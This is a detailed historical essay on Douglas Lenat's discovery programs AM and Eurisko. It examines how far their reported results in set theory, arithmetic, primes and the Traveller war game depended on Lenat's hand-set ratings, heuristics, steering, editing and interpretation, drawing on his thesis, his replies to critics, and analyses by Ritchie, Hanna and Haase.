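# How far the successes of AM and Eurisko depended on Douglas Lenat's own judgment

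## What AM and Eurisko were, and where a person's judgment can enter

AM and Eurisko are computer programs that Douglas Lenat, an American artificial intelligence researcher, developed at Stanford University between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s. AM started with about a hundred concepts from elementary set theory, none of them numbers, and built new concepts from existing ones until it reached arithmetic and prime numbers. Eurisko extended the method to other subjects, including a war game and microchip design, and to the rules that guided the search. Writers on AI cite both as early cases of machine discovery, and Eurisko as an early case of a program that improved itself. Lenat wrote the programs, ran them, judged much of their output and published the accounts of it, so it is hard to say what either program could do without him.

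### From AM to Eurisko

According to the journalist George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), AM grew out of Lenat's disappointment with Beings, a program he wrote after coming to Stanford in 1972. In Beings, about a hundred small pieces of code, with names like Psychologist and Loop Expert, cooperated to write other programs. It reproduced a well-known program by Patrick Winston of MIT but could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each piece only the facts needed for that job. He concluded that a known target is too easy to reach. For his next program, AM, he chose mathematical research, where one can explore without a particular goal. He planned to write down the relevant knowledge in advance, set the program running and add nothing more.

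The result was AM, which started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, according to Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976). From these it arrived at natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and at conjectures that mathematicians already knew, such as the unique factorization of every number into primes. Lenat told Johnson that the share of new concepts that turned out to be useful later fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. He thought this happened because rules written for sets worked badly on numbers and AM had no way to produce better ones.

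Eurisko was meant to supply new rules of thumb. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat dates the project to 1976 and recalls that it looked simple to make rules of thumb one more subject for AM to explore. The project was still unfinished in January 1979, when Lenat, in *AM article for AI Handbook*, described the work as recoding each rule so that other rules could operate on it. The early results were terrible. AM's operations for altering and combining ideas had worked on definitions a few lines long in the programming language Lisp, but the rules ran to a page or more. As Lenat gradually split the rules into many small fields, the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and usable new rules began to appear. Fleets from Eurisko won the national tournament of the war game Traveller in July 1981 and again in 1982.

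Lenat later turned to Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, and died in August 2023. According to the Eurisko page on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the source code of both programs has since turned up in the archives of Stanford's AI laboratory.

### Units, slots and the agenda

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that tells the program which action to try when certain conditions hold. The action may be a step to take or a way to judge a result. For example, when a concept turns out to have very few examples, one of AM's heuristics is to propose the task of generalizing it, because a slightly looser version might be more interesting.

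Eurisko stores each concept in a data structure called a unit, which consists of named fields called slots. The unit SetUnion, for instance, represents the operation that merges two sets into one. Its IsA slot lists the classes the operation belongs to (operations on sets, operations with two inputs, and operations whose output is of the same kind as their inputs). Its Worth slot holds the program's estimate of the unit's value on a scale from 0 to 1000, which is 650 for SetUnion. Other slots can hold a definition, examples or the name of the unit's creator. AM has the same structure, but its units are called "concepts" and its slots "facets".

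A unit inherits heuristics from the more general units it is linked to. Links lead from SetUnion up to Operation, so any heuristic stored with Operation is also available for SetUnion. In Eurisko, a heuristic is a unit with its own slots and Worth, so one heuristic can modify another.

The program picks its next task from an agenda, a list of tasks such as filling in examples of a concept. Each task comes with reasons for doing it, which determine its numerical priority. The program takes the task with the highest priority, gathers the relevant heuristics and runs them. The heuristics may fill a slot, create a concept or add more tasks to the agenda. AM had a single agenda, while Eurisko had one for each topic, such as games or number theory.

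AM's route to numbers shows how its parts worked together. Its task was to find examples of equal sets. A heuristic inherited from a more general concept tested random pairs of objects, and very few were equal. That result triggered the heuristic about rare examples, and AM generalized equality into several looser relations, one of which held whenever two collections had the same length. The natural numbers developed from this relation. Whether AM spent more time on such a concept depended on its interestingness, an estimate, also computed by heuristics, that the concept deserved more work.

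### What Lenat and others claimed

In 1979 Lenat presented AM as a demonstration that a few hundred general heuristics suffice to guide open-ended mathematical research, by which he meant proposing theorems, not proving them. His stated ambitions left room for a human partner. In his *Computers and Thought Lecture*, Lenat (1977) said that one ultimate goal of such research was to build tools that enhance people's mental capabilities. Ken Haase (1987), however, recalled in *Discovery Systems*, an MIT working paper, that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, and observed that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called AM a success for its novel behavior but a methodological failure because it lacked follow-up studies of why it succeeded and failed.

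Lenat claimed in 1983 that with Eurisko "very powerful new concepts, designs, and heuristics were indeed discovered mechanically", and he listed eight domains of work. Johnson told general readers that the program was creating concepts on its own, though he also mentioned some help from Lenat. The LessWrong page goes further and calls Eurisko one of the first recursively self-improving systems, meaning that its improvements help it improve again.

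Lenat also wrote in his 1983 paper that a program said to make discoveries should aspire to two goals: to use the same methods to find concepts, conjectures and heuristics in several domains, and to make at least a few useful discoveries that are new to mankind. He judged that Eurisko met these criteria well and AM did not.

Lenat's own account gives reason to discount the verdict on Eurisko somewhat. He named only two of the domains he had tried, Traveller and three-dimensional chip design, as areas where the program had found both valuable concepts and useful new heuristics. He conceded that it had devised no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. His thesis is inconsistent about whether AM met the second goal. In the opening summary he denies that AM found any mathematics new to mankind purely on its own, but in the evaluation chapter he counts a couple of its ideas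 as new.

A more basic difficulty is that both tests apply only to the output, regardless of who selected it. A program whose author discarded nine-tenths of its results by hand could pass both as easily as one that ran unattended.

### Why such a program needs a performance signal

A performance signal is whatever indicates to a system that one output is better than another, such as a score, the result of a game, a proof or a person's verdict. Any program that generates candidates in bulk needs such a signal to identify the good ones, because most candidates are poor. Lenat estimated that in the chip-design work, about one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device.

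Poor candidates do further damage in programs like these because each step builds on the results of earlier ones. AM at one point applied its operation Compose, which joins two operations into one, to Compose itself, and then composed the result with itself again. The resulting operation required five other operations as inputs and had almost no use. Left unchecked, this kind of process can fill a program's memory with well-formed but useless results.

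Lenat drew the same lesson. His conditions for automated discovery in the 1983 paper include ways to generate, prune and evaluate candidates, and also a way to run or simulate experiments. He said a human expert at a terminal could sometimes replace the experiments, but he thought this was never quite as good as having the field represented inside the machine.

A simulator can provide a grounded signal, meaning one fixed by something the system cannot alter. For example, the published rules of Traveller determine which fleet survives a battle, regardless of the program's own ratings. But the program can discover only what the simulator contains. In Lenat's example, a program given a simulator of Newton's mechanics might come up with Newton's laws or Lagrange's version of them, but not Einstein's.

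AM's position was weaker because its signal was only partly grounded. Arithmetic decides whether a conjecture holds for the numbers tried, but a true conjecture can be trivial, and nothing outside the program determined which truths were worth pursuing. Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* describes how some heuristics led AM to its discoveries and others rated those discoveries for utility and interestingness. In a footnote to his thesis, Lenat wrote that AM treated a reason as good if and only if a heuristic had classed it as good, and that the heuristics had therefore better be plausible. AM's judgments of interest thus came from the person who wrote the heuristics.

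### Four points of entry

A person can contribute to the performance signal before, during, and after a run, and between runs.

Before a run, the person chooses the starting concepts, the heuristics and the numbers attached to them. Lenat set the initial Worth of each of AM's 115 concepts by hand, with values between 100 and 600. For Traveller he added 146 units to Eurisko. The heuristics matter more, because they capture past experience of what has worked; in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982), Lenat calls them "compiled hindsight". A person can therefore build a result into the starting material without intending to. Lenat acknowledged in his thesis that if he already knew an idea, his heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge". The choice of data structures can have the same effect. In 1983 he wrote that AM's discovery of arithmetic had little significance, because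 AM started with the concept of a bag, a collection that may contain the same element more than once, and bags are the natural way to represent the inputs of arithmetic functions.

The user could steer either program during a run. AM's user could interrupt the program and raise or lower the interest of a concept, and Lenat estimated that good guidance made it two or three times as fast. He also stated that all the discoveries reported in the thesis came from unguided runs. If so, steering explains little of AM's published record, though a user who knew the right answer could easily have guided the program toward it. Eurisko's user could select a topic, which gave that topic much greater weight than the others. The program also kept a simple model of the user's interests, which helped determine what it worked on.

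Between runs, a person can cull the program's output and repair the program or its results. On the Traveller task, Lenat reviewed Eurisko's output after about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning. He deleted heuristics that he thought invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he "understood and liked". This review was a performance signal, and it changed the rules that would shape the next night's work. Lenat considered it important enough to claim 60 percent of the credit for the Traveller victory. As for repair, most of the number-theory concepts that Eurisko found were later "hand-smoothed", as when Lenat replaced a valid but slow method of factoring with an efficient one.

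Lenat also repaired AM, although the plan was to set it running and add nothing. He mentions in his thesis that he added some of its heuristics to correct specific problems. He considered it unfair to insert guidance that could help in only one situation. But a repair made after one run becomes part of the starting material for the next, and a reader who sees only the final list of 250 heuristics cannot tell which Lenat wrote in advance and which he wrote after watching the program go wrong.

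After a run, the person names the results, interprets them and chooses which to report. Sometimes the naming happens during the run. In a trace that Lenat published in 1979, AM creates a concept with the label "Numbers-with-2-divisors", and a few lines later the user renames it "Primes". This renaming still belongs with interpretation because, by Lenat's account, users renamed concepts for their own benefit, and the new name mainly changes how much a reader sees in the result. Interpretation can also include finishing the work. Lenat wrote that the very best examples of AM in action reached full fruition only after a human, namely himself, had developed them by hand. Selection is harder to trace because what an author leaves out seldom appears in print. Lenat's thesis summarizes "a good run" task by task, and in a footnote he treats the whole of AM's explorations as roughly equivalent to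 the best run so far. At least some figures exist for Eurisko's work in mathematics, where the program considered a thousand new concepts in about 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting. Lenat reports that human inspection later confirmed the ratings, but he doesn't say who did the inspecting or by what standard.

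## How AM scored its own ideas, and how its user steered it

Lenat writes in his thesis that AM's sole aim was to keep the ratings of its top tasks as high as possible, and that it could "never succeed or fail in any absolute sense". AM had no theorem to reach or opponent to beat, and these ratings made up most of the feedback on its performance. The credit for its results therefore depends on where the ratings came from.

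### One pass through the loop

Partway through a run, AM held a couple of hundred concepts, and most of their facets were blank. A typical task was to fill in one blank facet of one concept, and Lenat estimated that about 4,000 such tasks were open at any moment. He guessed that an observer would find perhaps six of these sensible. Each task took ten or twenty seconds of processor time, so AM could carry out only a small share of the possible tasks in a run.

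To find heuristics for the top task on the agenda, AM starts at the concept named in the task and climbs through its generalizations. For the task "fill in examples of set equality", it climbs from set equality to predicates, then to activities, and eventually to anything. It runs the most specific heuristics first because the general ones tend to be weaker. *Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries* (Lenat and Harris, 1977) reports that AM located about 35 candidate heuristics for a typical task, and about a dozen of them fired.

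A heuristic that proposes a new task must also supply a reason, which is an English sentence with a number from 0 to 1000. AM can't interpret the sentence; it can only check whether two reasons are identical. The number comes from a small formula inside the heuristic, and Lenat wrote each of these formulas.

The heuristic about rare examples, which led AM away from strict equality, shows how the scoring works. It applies when AM has tested a predicate on random items for at least ten seconds and found fewer than 5 percent as many successes as failures. The reason for generalizing the predicate then gets a score of three times the ratio of failures to successes. In the case Lenat describes, AM tried 244 random pairs of lists and found two equal pairs, so the reason scored 3 × 242/2, or 363.

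If a second heuristic proposes the same task for a different reason, AM adds that reason to the first and the task moves up the agenda. Repeating an old reason has little or no effect. Tasks similar to the one AM just finished get a bonus reason called "focus of attention", which tends to keep the program on one line of work. AM drops a task when the heuristics have run or the task has used up its allowance of time or memory.

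### The rating formula

One formula turns the reasons into a priority for the task:

priority = S × (0.2 × act + 0.3 × facet + 0.5 × concept)

The last three terms are the Worths of the act (such as "fill in" or "check"), the facet and the concept. S, the combined strength of the reasons, is the square root of the sum of their squared ratings, divided by 1000 and capped at 1.

As an example, Lenat calculates the priority of the task "check examples of Primes". The act has a Worth of 100, the facet 700 and the concept 800, and their weighted sum is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. Four reasons support the task, with ratings of 200, 300, 200 and 500. The squares of these ratings add up to 420,000, whose square root is about 648, so S is 0.648. The priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408.

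Without the reason rated 500, the task's priority would fall to about 260. If Primes had a Worth of 100 instead of 800, it would fall to about 181. A fifth reason rated 200 would add only 19 points, because squaring the ratings favors one strong reason over several weak ones. The priority also determines the task's budget, which is roughly one second for every 10 points and one memory cell for every two. AM therefore gets to a concept with a low Worth later and spends less time and memory on it.

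Lenat called the formula an ad hoc first guess that he had never needed to change. He thought its exact form was unimportant as long as better reasons and worthier concepts raised a task's priority and repeated reasons did not. However, one sample agenda entry in the thesis doesn't fit the formula. It has a priority of 300 and reasons rated 100, 100 and 200, but the formula can't give more than 245 with those reasons, even if the act, the facet and the concept all have the maximum Worth. The entry was probably an illustration rather than a copy of AM's output.

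Lenat fixed the Worths of the acts and facets himself. He warned that "Examples" should outrank "Specializations", or AM might keep narrowing a concept until nothing was left in it. Only the reasons' ratings and the concept's Worth in the formula could change during a run, and both changed by rules he had written.

### What counted as interesting

The heuristics for interestingness mostly test formal features of a concept. One favors an operation whose inputs and outputs are the same kind. Another favors a composition of two operations that preserves unusual properties of both. A collection scores well if all its elements are mildly interesting in exactly the same way. To rate a concept, AM collects the tests attached to it and to its generalizations and takes a weighted average of the results.

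Other heuristics favor surprising results. AM defined multiplication in four separate ways, and when the definitions turned out to agree, it gave multiplication a high Worth. AM gathered the evidence for tests like this itself, but Lenat decided that agreement between separate definitions should count in a concept's favor.

The tests worked less well on concepts far from set theory. Lenat and Harris give the example of a rule that counted the union of two sets as interesting if it had properties that neither set had. AM had derived addition from union, so it applied the rule to pairs of primes whose sum is also prime. It searched fruitlessly for properties of the sum that neither of the smaller primes had. AM was soon working on "prime triples", which Lenat and Harris considered irrational to investigate.

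In *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*, the talk for his doctoral examination, Lenat (1976) said he had attached the starting Worths "ad-hoc" to avoid the metaphysics of the question. A concept's Worth could change later. Equality, for instance, started very low and rose as AM found such things as sets whose members were all equal. When AM created a concept, the heuristic that created it also set its first Worth. The heuristic that produced the primes averages the Worths of the operation, its inputs, its outputs and the extreme output in question, along with a figure for how many examples of the outputs AM knows. A new concept's first Worth therefore came largely from older Worths, though later findings could raise or lower it.

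Some evidence suggests that AM's ratings did more than copy Lenat's opinions. AM rated numbers with unusually many divisors as promising. Lenat disagreed at first but later conceded that they were. He added that AM had proved him wrong in this way only twice, and that in dozens of other cases he thought it was getting nowhere and was right.

Lenat and Harris write that half the concepts AM created in a one-hour run of 200 tasks were "losers", in the judgment of both AM and "the author", and that half of the rest were of only marginal interest. That leaves about a quarter that were more interesting, but accounts differ on how many concepts AM created. Lenat said in his talk that a run of the same length produced 135 new concepts, while Lenat and Harris write that the total tripled from 115, which means about 230 new ones. A quarter is about 34 concepts by the first count and 58 by the second.

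### What the user could do

AM printed a running account of its work, and because each task took ten seconds or more, the user could follow every choice. The user could change a concept's interest score or name, or ask AM to explain what it was doing. AM also printed the top few tasks on its agenda, and the user could have it work on one of the others instead of the first.

In one pair of runs, a user's instruction changed what AM found. AM had defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way. It found no pattern in them and reported that it would forget the concept unless it soon found links to others. According to Lenat, a user then repeated the session and told AM to keep studying these numbers. This time AM singled out the odd ones and found that each is a prime plus 2. Lenat called the situation an "unstable equilibrium", because a slight push could make AM spend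 a lot of time on such numbers.

In that second run, AM made the observation, and the user judged that the concept deserved more work. AM was supposed to make that judgment itself using its measure of interestingness, but one instruction from the user was enough to override it. A user with mathematical training could improve the program's results this way without giving it any facts about numbers.

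Lenat said in his talk that when he guided AM, it made the same discoveries in about a third of the processor time, which fits the estimate in his thesis. His guidance may also have let AM get further, since the unguided run stopped after an hour partly because it had run out of memory. A guided run would presumably have filled less memory with poor concepts.

### From sets to the Goldbach conjecture

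Lenat presented the following chain of results as the work of AM running without guidance. The table separates what he supplied beforehand from what the program and the user did during the run.

| Result | Supplied beforehand | Done by the program | Done by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers (Task 44) | Definitions of equality, sets and bags; rules for loosening a definition | Loosened equality to "same length" and reduced each collection to a bag of identical marks | Named these bags "Numbers" |
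| Multiplication (Task 57) | Set operations; a rule for repeating an operation | Carried set operations over to numbers | Naming at most |
| Divisors (before Task 65) | A rule for examining the inverse of an interesting operation | Inverted multiplication | Naming at most |
| Primes (Tasks 66–67) | A rule for examining extreme cases | Isolated the numbers with two divisors and raised their rating | Named them "Primes" |
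| Unique factorization (Tasks 79–80) | Methods for proposing patterns and testing them on examples | Found that each number above 1 in its examples had a single factorization into primes | Named the conjecture |
| Goldbach conjecture (Tasks 84–106) | The same methods | Found that the even numbers above 2 in its examples were sums of two primes | Asked for an explanation and named the conjecture |

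The first row depends on a simple code edit. Lenat had given AM a recursive definition of equality, which compares the first elements of two lists and then compares the remainders in the same way. One of AM's rules for generalizing a definition is to delete a condition. Deleting the comparison of first elements leaves a definition that only checks whether both lists end together, so it tests for equal length. Deleting the other condition gives "has the same first element", which led to nothing useful. It is disputed whether AM or Lenat took the next step, from bags of identical marks to numbers.

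The primes are the best evidence for AM's own scoring, because no one had to tell AM during the run that they mattered. During Task 66, AM found 24 numbers with exactly two divisors, with no pattern among them, and 11 numbers with three divisors, all of them perfect squares. In the next task it took the square roots of these squares and found that every root had two divisors. AM put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the interestingness of the two-divisor numbers from 100 to 600. The user named them "Primes" only after that.

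AM's path to the primes, however, closely follows one that Lenat had laid out in reverse. In both the thesis and the talk, he explains how a mathematician might have come upon primes by working backward, with a rule of thumb for each step. Primes are extreme cases of divisors, divisors come from inverting multiplication, and multiplication comes from simpler operations. He then describes AM as running such rules forward, and suggests that one could collect them by analyzing many discoveries and writing down a new rule whenever the analysis needs one. He says he gathered AM's heuristics by introspection, and doesn't say that he chose them by analyzing the discovery of primes. The unconscious encoding that he acknowledged remains possible, but "look at extreme cases" is useful in so many other places that its presence in the program doesn't show whether such encoding occurred.

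AM's ratings of the two conjectures also followed from a rule Lenat had written. When AM created the concept of primes as an extreme case of divisors, a heuristic attached a note that conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division would be natural and probably useful. Unique factorization matched the note, so AM reported that it might be very useful. Goldbach's conjecture concerns addition, so AM predicted that it would be "cute but useless". When the user asked why, AM repeated the note's reasoning. Lenat considered the prediction quite correct. If so, its accuracy came largely from the note, since AM had not tried to use either conjecture for anything.

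Lenat edited the record of these events that readers see. The excerpt in the thesis shows nine of the 43 tasks from 65 to 107. Lenat cut the others as tangential to the development he wanted to show, although he considered about half of them interesting in themselves. He also reworded some of the output. He noted that AM had defined the set of numbers that the divisors operation maps to a "doubleton", a set with two members, and that he had translated this as "Numbers-with-2-divisors". The label that the user replaced with "Primes" was therefore already Lenat's paraphrase. When Lenat reprinted the excerpt in 1979, he described it as just what AM had typed, apart from a few lines put into plainer English and some earlier renamings.

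### Lenat's experiments on the tuning

AM had so many hand-set numbers that a reader might suspect Lenat of adjusting them until the right results came out. He tested for this by changing parts of AM and observing the effects. These tests are the closest thing to an ablation of AM, in which one part is removed and the program is rerun to see how much that part contributed.

To test how much the numbers mattered, Lenat radically altered the starting Worths and, separately, mutilated the formula for priorities. He said in his talk that AM's behavior generally got worse but was much more robust than he had expected. Changing the 5 percent limit in the rule about rarely satisfied predicates to 1 percent or 25 percent made virtually no difference. He explained that a productive line of work had many reasons behind it, so exact values mattered only when AM had no good reason to do anything in particular.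 This is fairly good evidence that AM didn't depend on finely tuned numbers, though it rests on Lenat's own account of AM's behavior.

In another test, AM alternated between the task at the top of the agenda and one chosen at random. It ran at half its normal speed, and Lenat wrote that this "totally destroys its credibility" as a rational researcher in the eyes of the user. AM would slow down by exactly this much if the random tasks contributed nothing and it did all its useful work in the other half of its time. The result therefore fits the view that AM's ratings picked out nearly all the worthwhile tasks, and it isn't evidence that the order of tasks hardly mattered. Only a run in which every task was random could show how AM would do without the ratings.

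The remark about credibility also shows that Lenat judged AM partly by how sensible it looked to the person watching. He wrote in the thesis that the trace of AM's actions is what counts, not its final results, and that a few bizarre choices would greatly lower a user's opinion of the program.

Lenat also removed concepts and heuristics, in some cases only a week before his examination in May 1976. He had expected that removing a key concept such as equality, or a key heuristic such as the one for repeating an operation, would destroy most of AM's discoveries. In his talk he called this "partly true". He was surprised that AM reached many common concepts by several routes, so no single concept or heuristic was critical. He would have had to remove many concepts to keep AM from finding multiplication, for example. In the thesis summary he puts more emphasis on the "tremendous impact" that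 a few key concepts had, again citing equality.

In the last test, Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry and left the heuristics unchanged. AM generalized the equality of lines, angles and triangles into relations that people call parallel, similar and congruent. It also reinterpreted Goldbach's conjecture in terms of angles, proposing that any angle up to 180 degrees is, to within one degree, the sum of two angles whose measures are prime numbers. Lenat judged AM almost as productive in geometry as in its original field, though he conceded that without diagrams to check against, it was bound to propose many implausible conjectures. The result is evidence that the heuristics could lead to more than arithmetic. But Lenat again chose the starting concepts, in a subject whose main ideas he knew, and the most recognizable results came from loosening equality, which had also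 led AM to numbers.

These tests show that AM did not depend on exact numbers or, for the most part, on any single item. They don't show how much it depended on the heuristics as a whole. Lenat explains that heuristics in an ordinary search program narrow down a set of legal moves, so removing one widens the search. AM's heuristics instead proposed everything it could do, so removing one left it with fewer options. Changing the priorities only reordered tasks that the heuristics had already proposed as plausible. Lenat noted that restricting what the program proposes matters more than ranking the proposals well, and that his experiments confirmed this. AM therefore depended most on its heuristics, where his own choices were most concentrated.

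Removing one heuristic from a set of 250 is a weak test of the set, especially when the remaining ones offer several routes to the same result. A stronger test would give AM a set written by someone else, or written before anyone had seen the program run. Lenat did apply a stricter standard to one kind of material he supplied. Early on he gave AM "intuitions", small simulations of things like seesaws and elevators that it could consult but not inspect. He found that they led only to relationships he had foreseen when he wrote them, decided that this "wasn't fair" and removed them all. He could tell this because each intuition led directly to its results. Heuristics work together over many steps, so it is much harder to tell what their author foresaw.

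Someone could still attempt the stronger test, because the programmer white-flame has collected AM's source files from the Stanford archive in *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*. One file is much newer than the rest, and white-flame warns that a working copy might need an older version, so anyone repeating the 1976 runs would first have to work out which files belong together.

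## Whether AM made its discoveries or Lenat read them into its output

Until someone gets the archived code running, readers know AM almost entirely through Lenat's written account. To credit AM with a discovery, they must be able to trace it from the starting concepts, through the listed heuristics, to the result. A missing step may have come from a general rule that Lenat didn't print, from special-purpose code, or from his own reading of the output. In *AM: a case study in AI methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) tried to trace the steps and found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance".

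### Where the account and the program come apart

Ritchie and Hanna used AM as an example of a style of research they objected to. Their paper begins with what John McCarthy had called the "look-ma-no-hands" approach, in which someone writes a large program, gets one or two impressive printouts and publishes the fact. By the 1980s researchers usually added a written theory of how the program worked, but Ritchie and Hanna warned that the theory might not match the program in detail. The program's success would then lend credibility to a theory it didn't implement, and nobody would examine the theory on its own merits.

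Lenat drafted a reply in October 1982, before the critique was published. The draft answers the critics page by page, so it preserves many of their questions. Lenat wrote that he strongly agreed with their moral and only wished they had dissected someone else's program. He added that rereading AM's code sent shivers down his spine. The critique appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in August 1984, followed directly by a paper in which Lenat and Brown discuss why AM had succeeded.

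Lenat's answers settle some of the questions, which were about bookkeeping. The critics asked how a heuristic rule could begin with a condition such as "After trying to...", when rules are supposed to look only at the current situation. Lenat explained that AM ran the relevant rules in order and then ran them all again, keeping a detailed trace of the task, so a rule could check whether the others had found anything. The critics also noticed that many rules in the thesis appendix seemed to lack their first condition. Lenat had left it out because it would have repeated the section heading in each of the 242 rules.

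The critics also asked how AM handled its "Suggest" rules, which propose new tasks. Lenat answered that AM kept them in one long list and ran them all whenever the priority of the top task fell below a slowly changing threshold. The critics had already guessed this, and Lenat took their correct guess as a sign that the thesis wasn't too sloppy. He also mentioned that the location of these rules had changed from month to month. Because the program was changing while Lenat worked on it, a reader of the thesis can't be sure that every reported result came from the same version.

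The dispute over AM's control structure matters more to the question of who deserves credit for the discoveries. Lenat had written that AM repeatedly takes the top task from its agenda and tries to carry it out, and that this was the whole control structure. The critics objected that some heuristics were not separate rules, because Lenat had woven them into other code. He replied that they had misunderstood him, and that the control code was as simple as he had said but the rules were complicated. One large block of code for finding examples of something might appear in his list as three rules. If each block is counted as one rule, AM had about 150 rules instead of 243, "but some of those 150 rules were very big".

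This answer resolves the doubt about the control loop but not the doubt about the heuristics. A reader of the thesis sees 243 short rules of thumb, most of which sound general. If several of them were one piece of code, the list doesn't show what each contributed or whether the code did something that none of the English versions mentions. Conversely, Lenat also says in the appendix that AM's code held more rules than the list, partly because many were never used and partly because many single entries stood for several rules in Lisp. Both statements can be true of different entries, but together they make it unclear what "a few hundred general heuristics" means. They also weaken the experiments in which Lenat removed one heuristic at a time, since he may have removed code that combined several.

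Other rules depend on words that the thesis doesn't define. Rule 218 applies if two expressions are "structurally similar", and Rule 129 replaces a value with a "very similar" one. A mathematician can supply a sensible meaning for these words, but a program needs an exact test, and whoever writes that test could easily build their own judgment into it. If Lenat had adjusted the test until it accepted the pairs he knew to be related, the printed rule would read the same. He conceded in the draft that the rules "have not been adequately detailed", but he didn't spell out these two.

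Rule 2 raises the priority of any task involving a concept that the user has recently referred to. The critics listed this as another way for information to enter the program, and it bears on Lenat's statement that all his reported discoveries came from unguided runs. The user in the published excerpt names concepts and asks for an explanation. If AM counted these as references, a user who only typed "Primes" would have raised the priority of tasks involving primes. The rule as printed doesn't show whether this happened. The effect on the discovery of primes would be small, because AM had raised their rating before the user named them, but it could have been larger for the conjectures that followed.

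Lenat had called some passages of AM's code a "hack", which a suspicious reader could take to mean code written to produce a particular mathematical result. Lenat answered that he had meant knowledge about writing programs in Interlisp, the dialect of Lisp he used, and nothing specific to mathematics or to AM's behavior. He regretted the word. He also conceded that these obscure passages were central to why and how AM worked. AM had begun as a thesis on automatic programming, under Cordell Green, and "a fundamental source of power" in it was the synthesis and testing of tiny Lisp programs.

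In the abstract of his thesis, Lenat presented AM as developing concepts under the guidance of a large body of heuristic rules. By 1982 he was saying that much of its power came from code that the printed rules didn't describe. Ritchie and Hanna had suspected that much of the real discovery work happened in unexplained procedures, and the draft largely confirms this. It gives no sign that Lenat faked anything, and code that writes and tests small programs may be general. But the list of heuristics covers only part of the program, so it isn't enough to judge AM by.

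Two other discrepancies support the same conclusion. In his 1977 conference paper *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, Lenat claimed that AM rediscovers hundreds of common concepts in one hour. Even by the higher of his two counts for such a run, AM produced only about 115 new concepts, excluding the losers. In *Your Paper on Heuristics* (1981), Bobrow, a colleague at Xerox, told Lenat that a later paper of his read "like an ARPA proposal", referring to the agency that funded much of this research, and that the advertising obscured the results.

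The other discrepancy concerns the primes, AM's best-known result. The thesis credits them to the rule for examining extreme cases. Haase credits a different heuristic, which applies when some but not all members of one class also belong to another. By his account, AM found that some factorizations were pairs, defined the set of those that were, and searched for the numbers that had them. Both routes lead to the primes, and Lenat did say that AM reached many concepts by more than one route, but Haase had studied AM closely enough to rebuild part of it and still explained the discovery differently.

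### How lists became numbers

AM's most important step depended on code of the kind that the critics found obscure. At this point AM had two relations on lists. Lenat had supplied LIST-EQUAL, and AM had loosened it to SAME-SIZE by deleting a condition. A heuristic called CANONIZE took a strict relation and its looser version and looked for a function f that connects them:

SAME-SIZE(x, y) if and only if LIST-EQUAL(f(x), f(y))

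A function f that replaces every element of a list with the same token, T, meets this condition. The lists (a b c) and (d e e) have the same size but aren't equal, and f turns both into (T T T). It turns (a b), which has a different size, into (T T). Each list of Ts is a standard representative of all lists of its length. The set of these representatives was Bags-of-Ts, which Lenat renamed "Numbers". Applying the bag operations to this set gives arithmetic. For example, joining (T T) to (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which is addition.

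Lenat describes what f must do in CANONIZE but not how AM finds it. Haase explains that the heuristic was much less general than this description suggests. SAME-SIZE divides lists into groups by length, a division called a partition. CANONIZE recognized only a handful of partitions, fixed in advance, that result from trivial changes to a list, such as reordering, adding, deleting or altering its elements. Two lists have the same size when altering the elements of one can turn it into the other, so the partition AM needed was among those CANONIZE could handle.

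AM used CANONIZE only once, and Haase thinks its design made this inevitable. CANONIZE could work only with alterations of structure, and the numbers it produced were bags of identical tokens, which have almost no structure to alter. A general version could have been used again on numbers. It could have grouped them by their remainder after division by 3, so that 1, 4, 7 and 10 belong together, and chosen one representative for each group, which would have been a start on modular arithmetic. It could also have grouped pairs of numbers, so that 1 over 2 counts as the same as 2 over 4, and arrived at fractions.

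This history is awkward for Lenat because he had removed AM's "intuitions" for leading only to results he had foreseen. CANONIZE is worded generally, but in practice it came close to having the same fault. Its single use doesn't prove that he wrote it with numbers in mind, since he may have meant it for lists in general and found that only one case came up. Even so, no other step in AM's route from sets to primes relied so heavily on a heuristic that happened to fit.

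AM had one token list for each group of same-sized lists, but it never represented the groups themselves as objects. Haase's other objection is that Lenat supplied the connection between the lists and the groups when he named the concept "Numbers". The connection matters because standing for every collection of three things is what makes (T T T) the number three. Haase recognizes that one could dismiss this objection as merely philosophical, since perhaps nothing is missing if people read the program as having numbers and it behaves accordingly.

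Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, had criticized his colleagues for giving parts of their programs names that overstated what the code did. The remedy is to remove the name and see what is left, which also shows how much the name contributed. Without the name "Numbers", AM still had an operation that joined bags of tokens and another that repeated the joining. It had four separate definitions of the second operation, and they agreed. It had also found that the bags with exactly three divisors in its examples were all squares. These results came from running code on examples, and Lenat's reading fit them without adjustment, whereas a fanciful one would soon have failed.

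Lenat therefore recognized arithmetic in AM's output rather than inventing it. But he also knew that arithmetic matters, which AM could not determine. In a memo of April 1986, Haase wrote that AM rated Bags-of-Ts as interesting because CANONIZE had produced it. Any other product of CANONIZE might have received the same rating. Readers recognized from the name that this product was the foundation of a field people had studied for more than two thousand years, and much of the excitement about AM depended on that recognition.

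### Why small changes to Lisp produced mathematics

Lenat's 1982 remark about tiny Lisp programs became his main explanation of AM's success. In his paper on Eurisko, he describes AM as an automatic programming system whose basic actions were changes to Lisp code. Each mathematical concept had a short function that tested whether something was an example of it. AM could combine two functions, substitute one for another, drop an input or remove a recursive step. When the original concept was useful, the altered one often was too. Lenat attributes AM's high "hit rate", the share of results that were useful, to a "deep relationship" between Lisp and mathematics.

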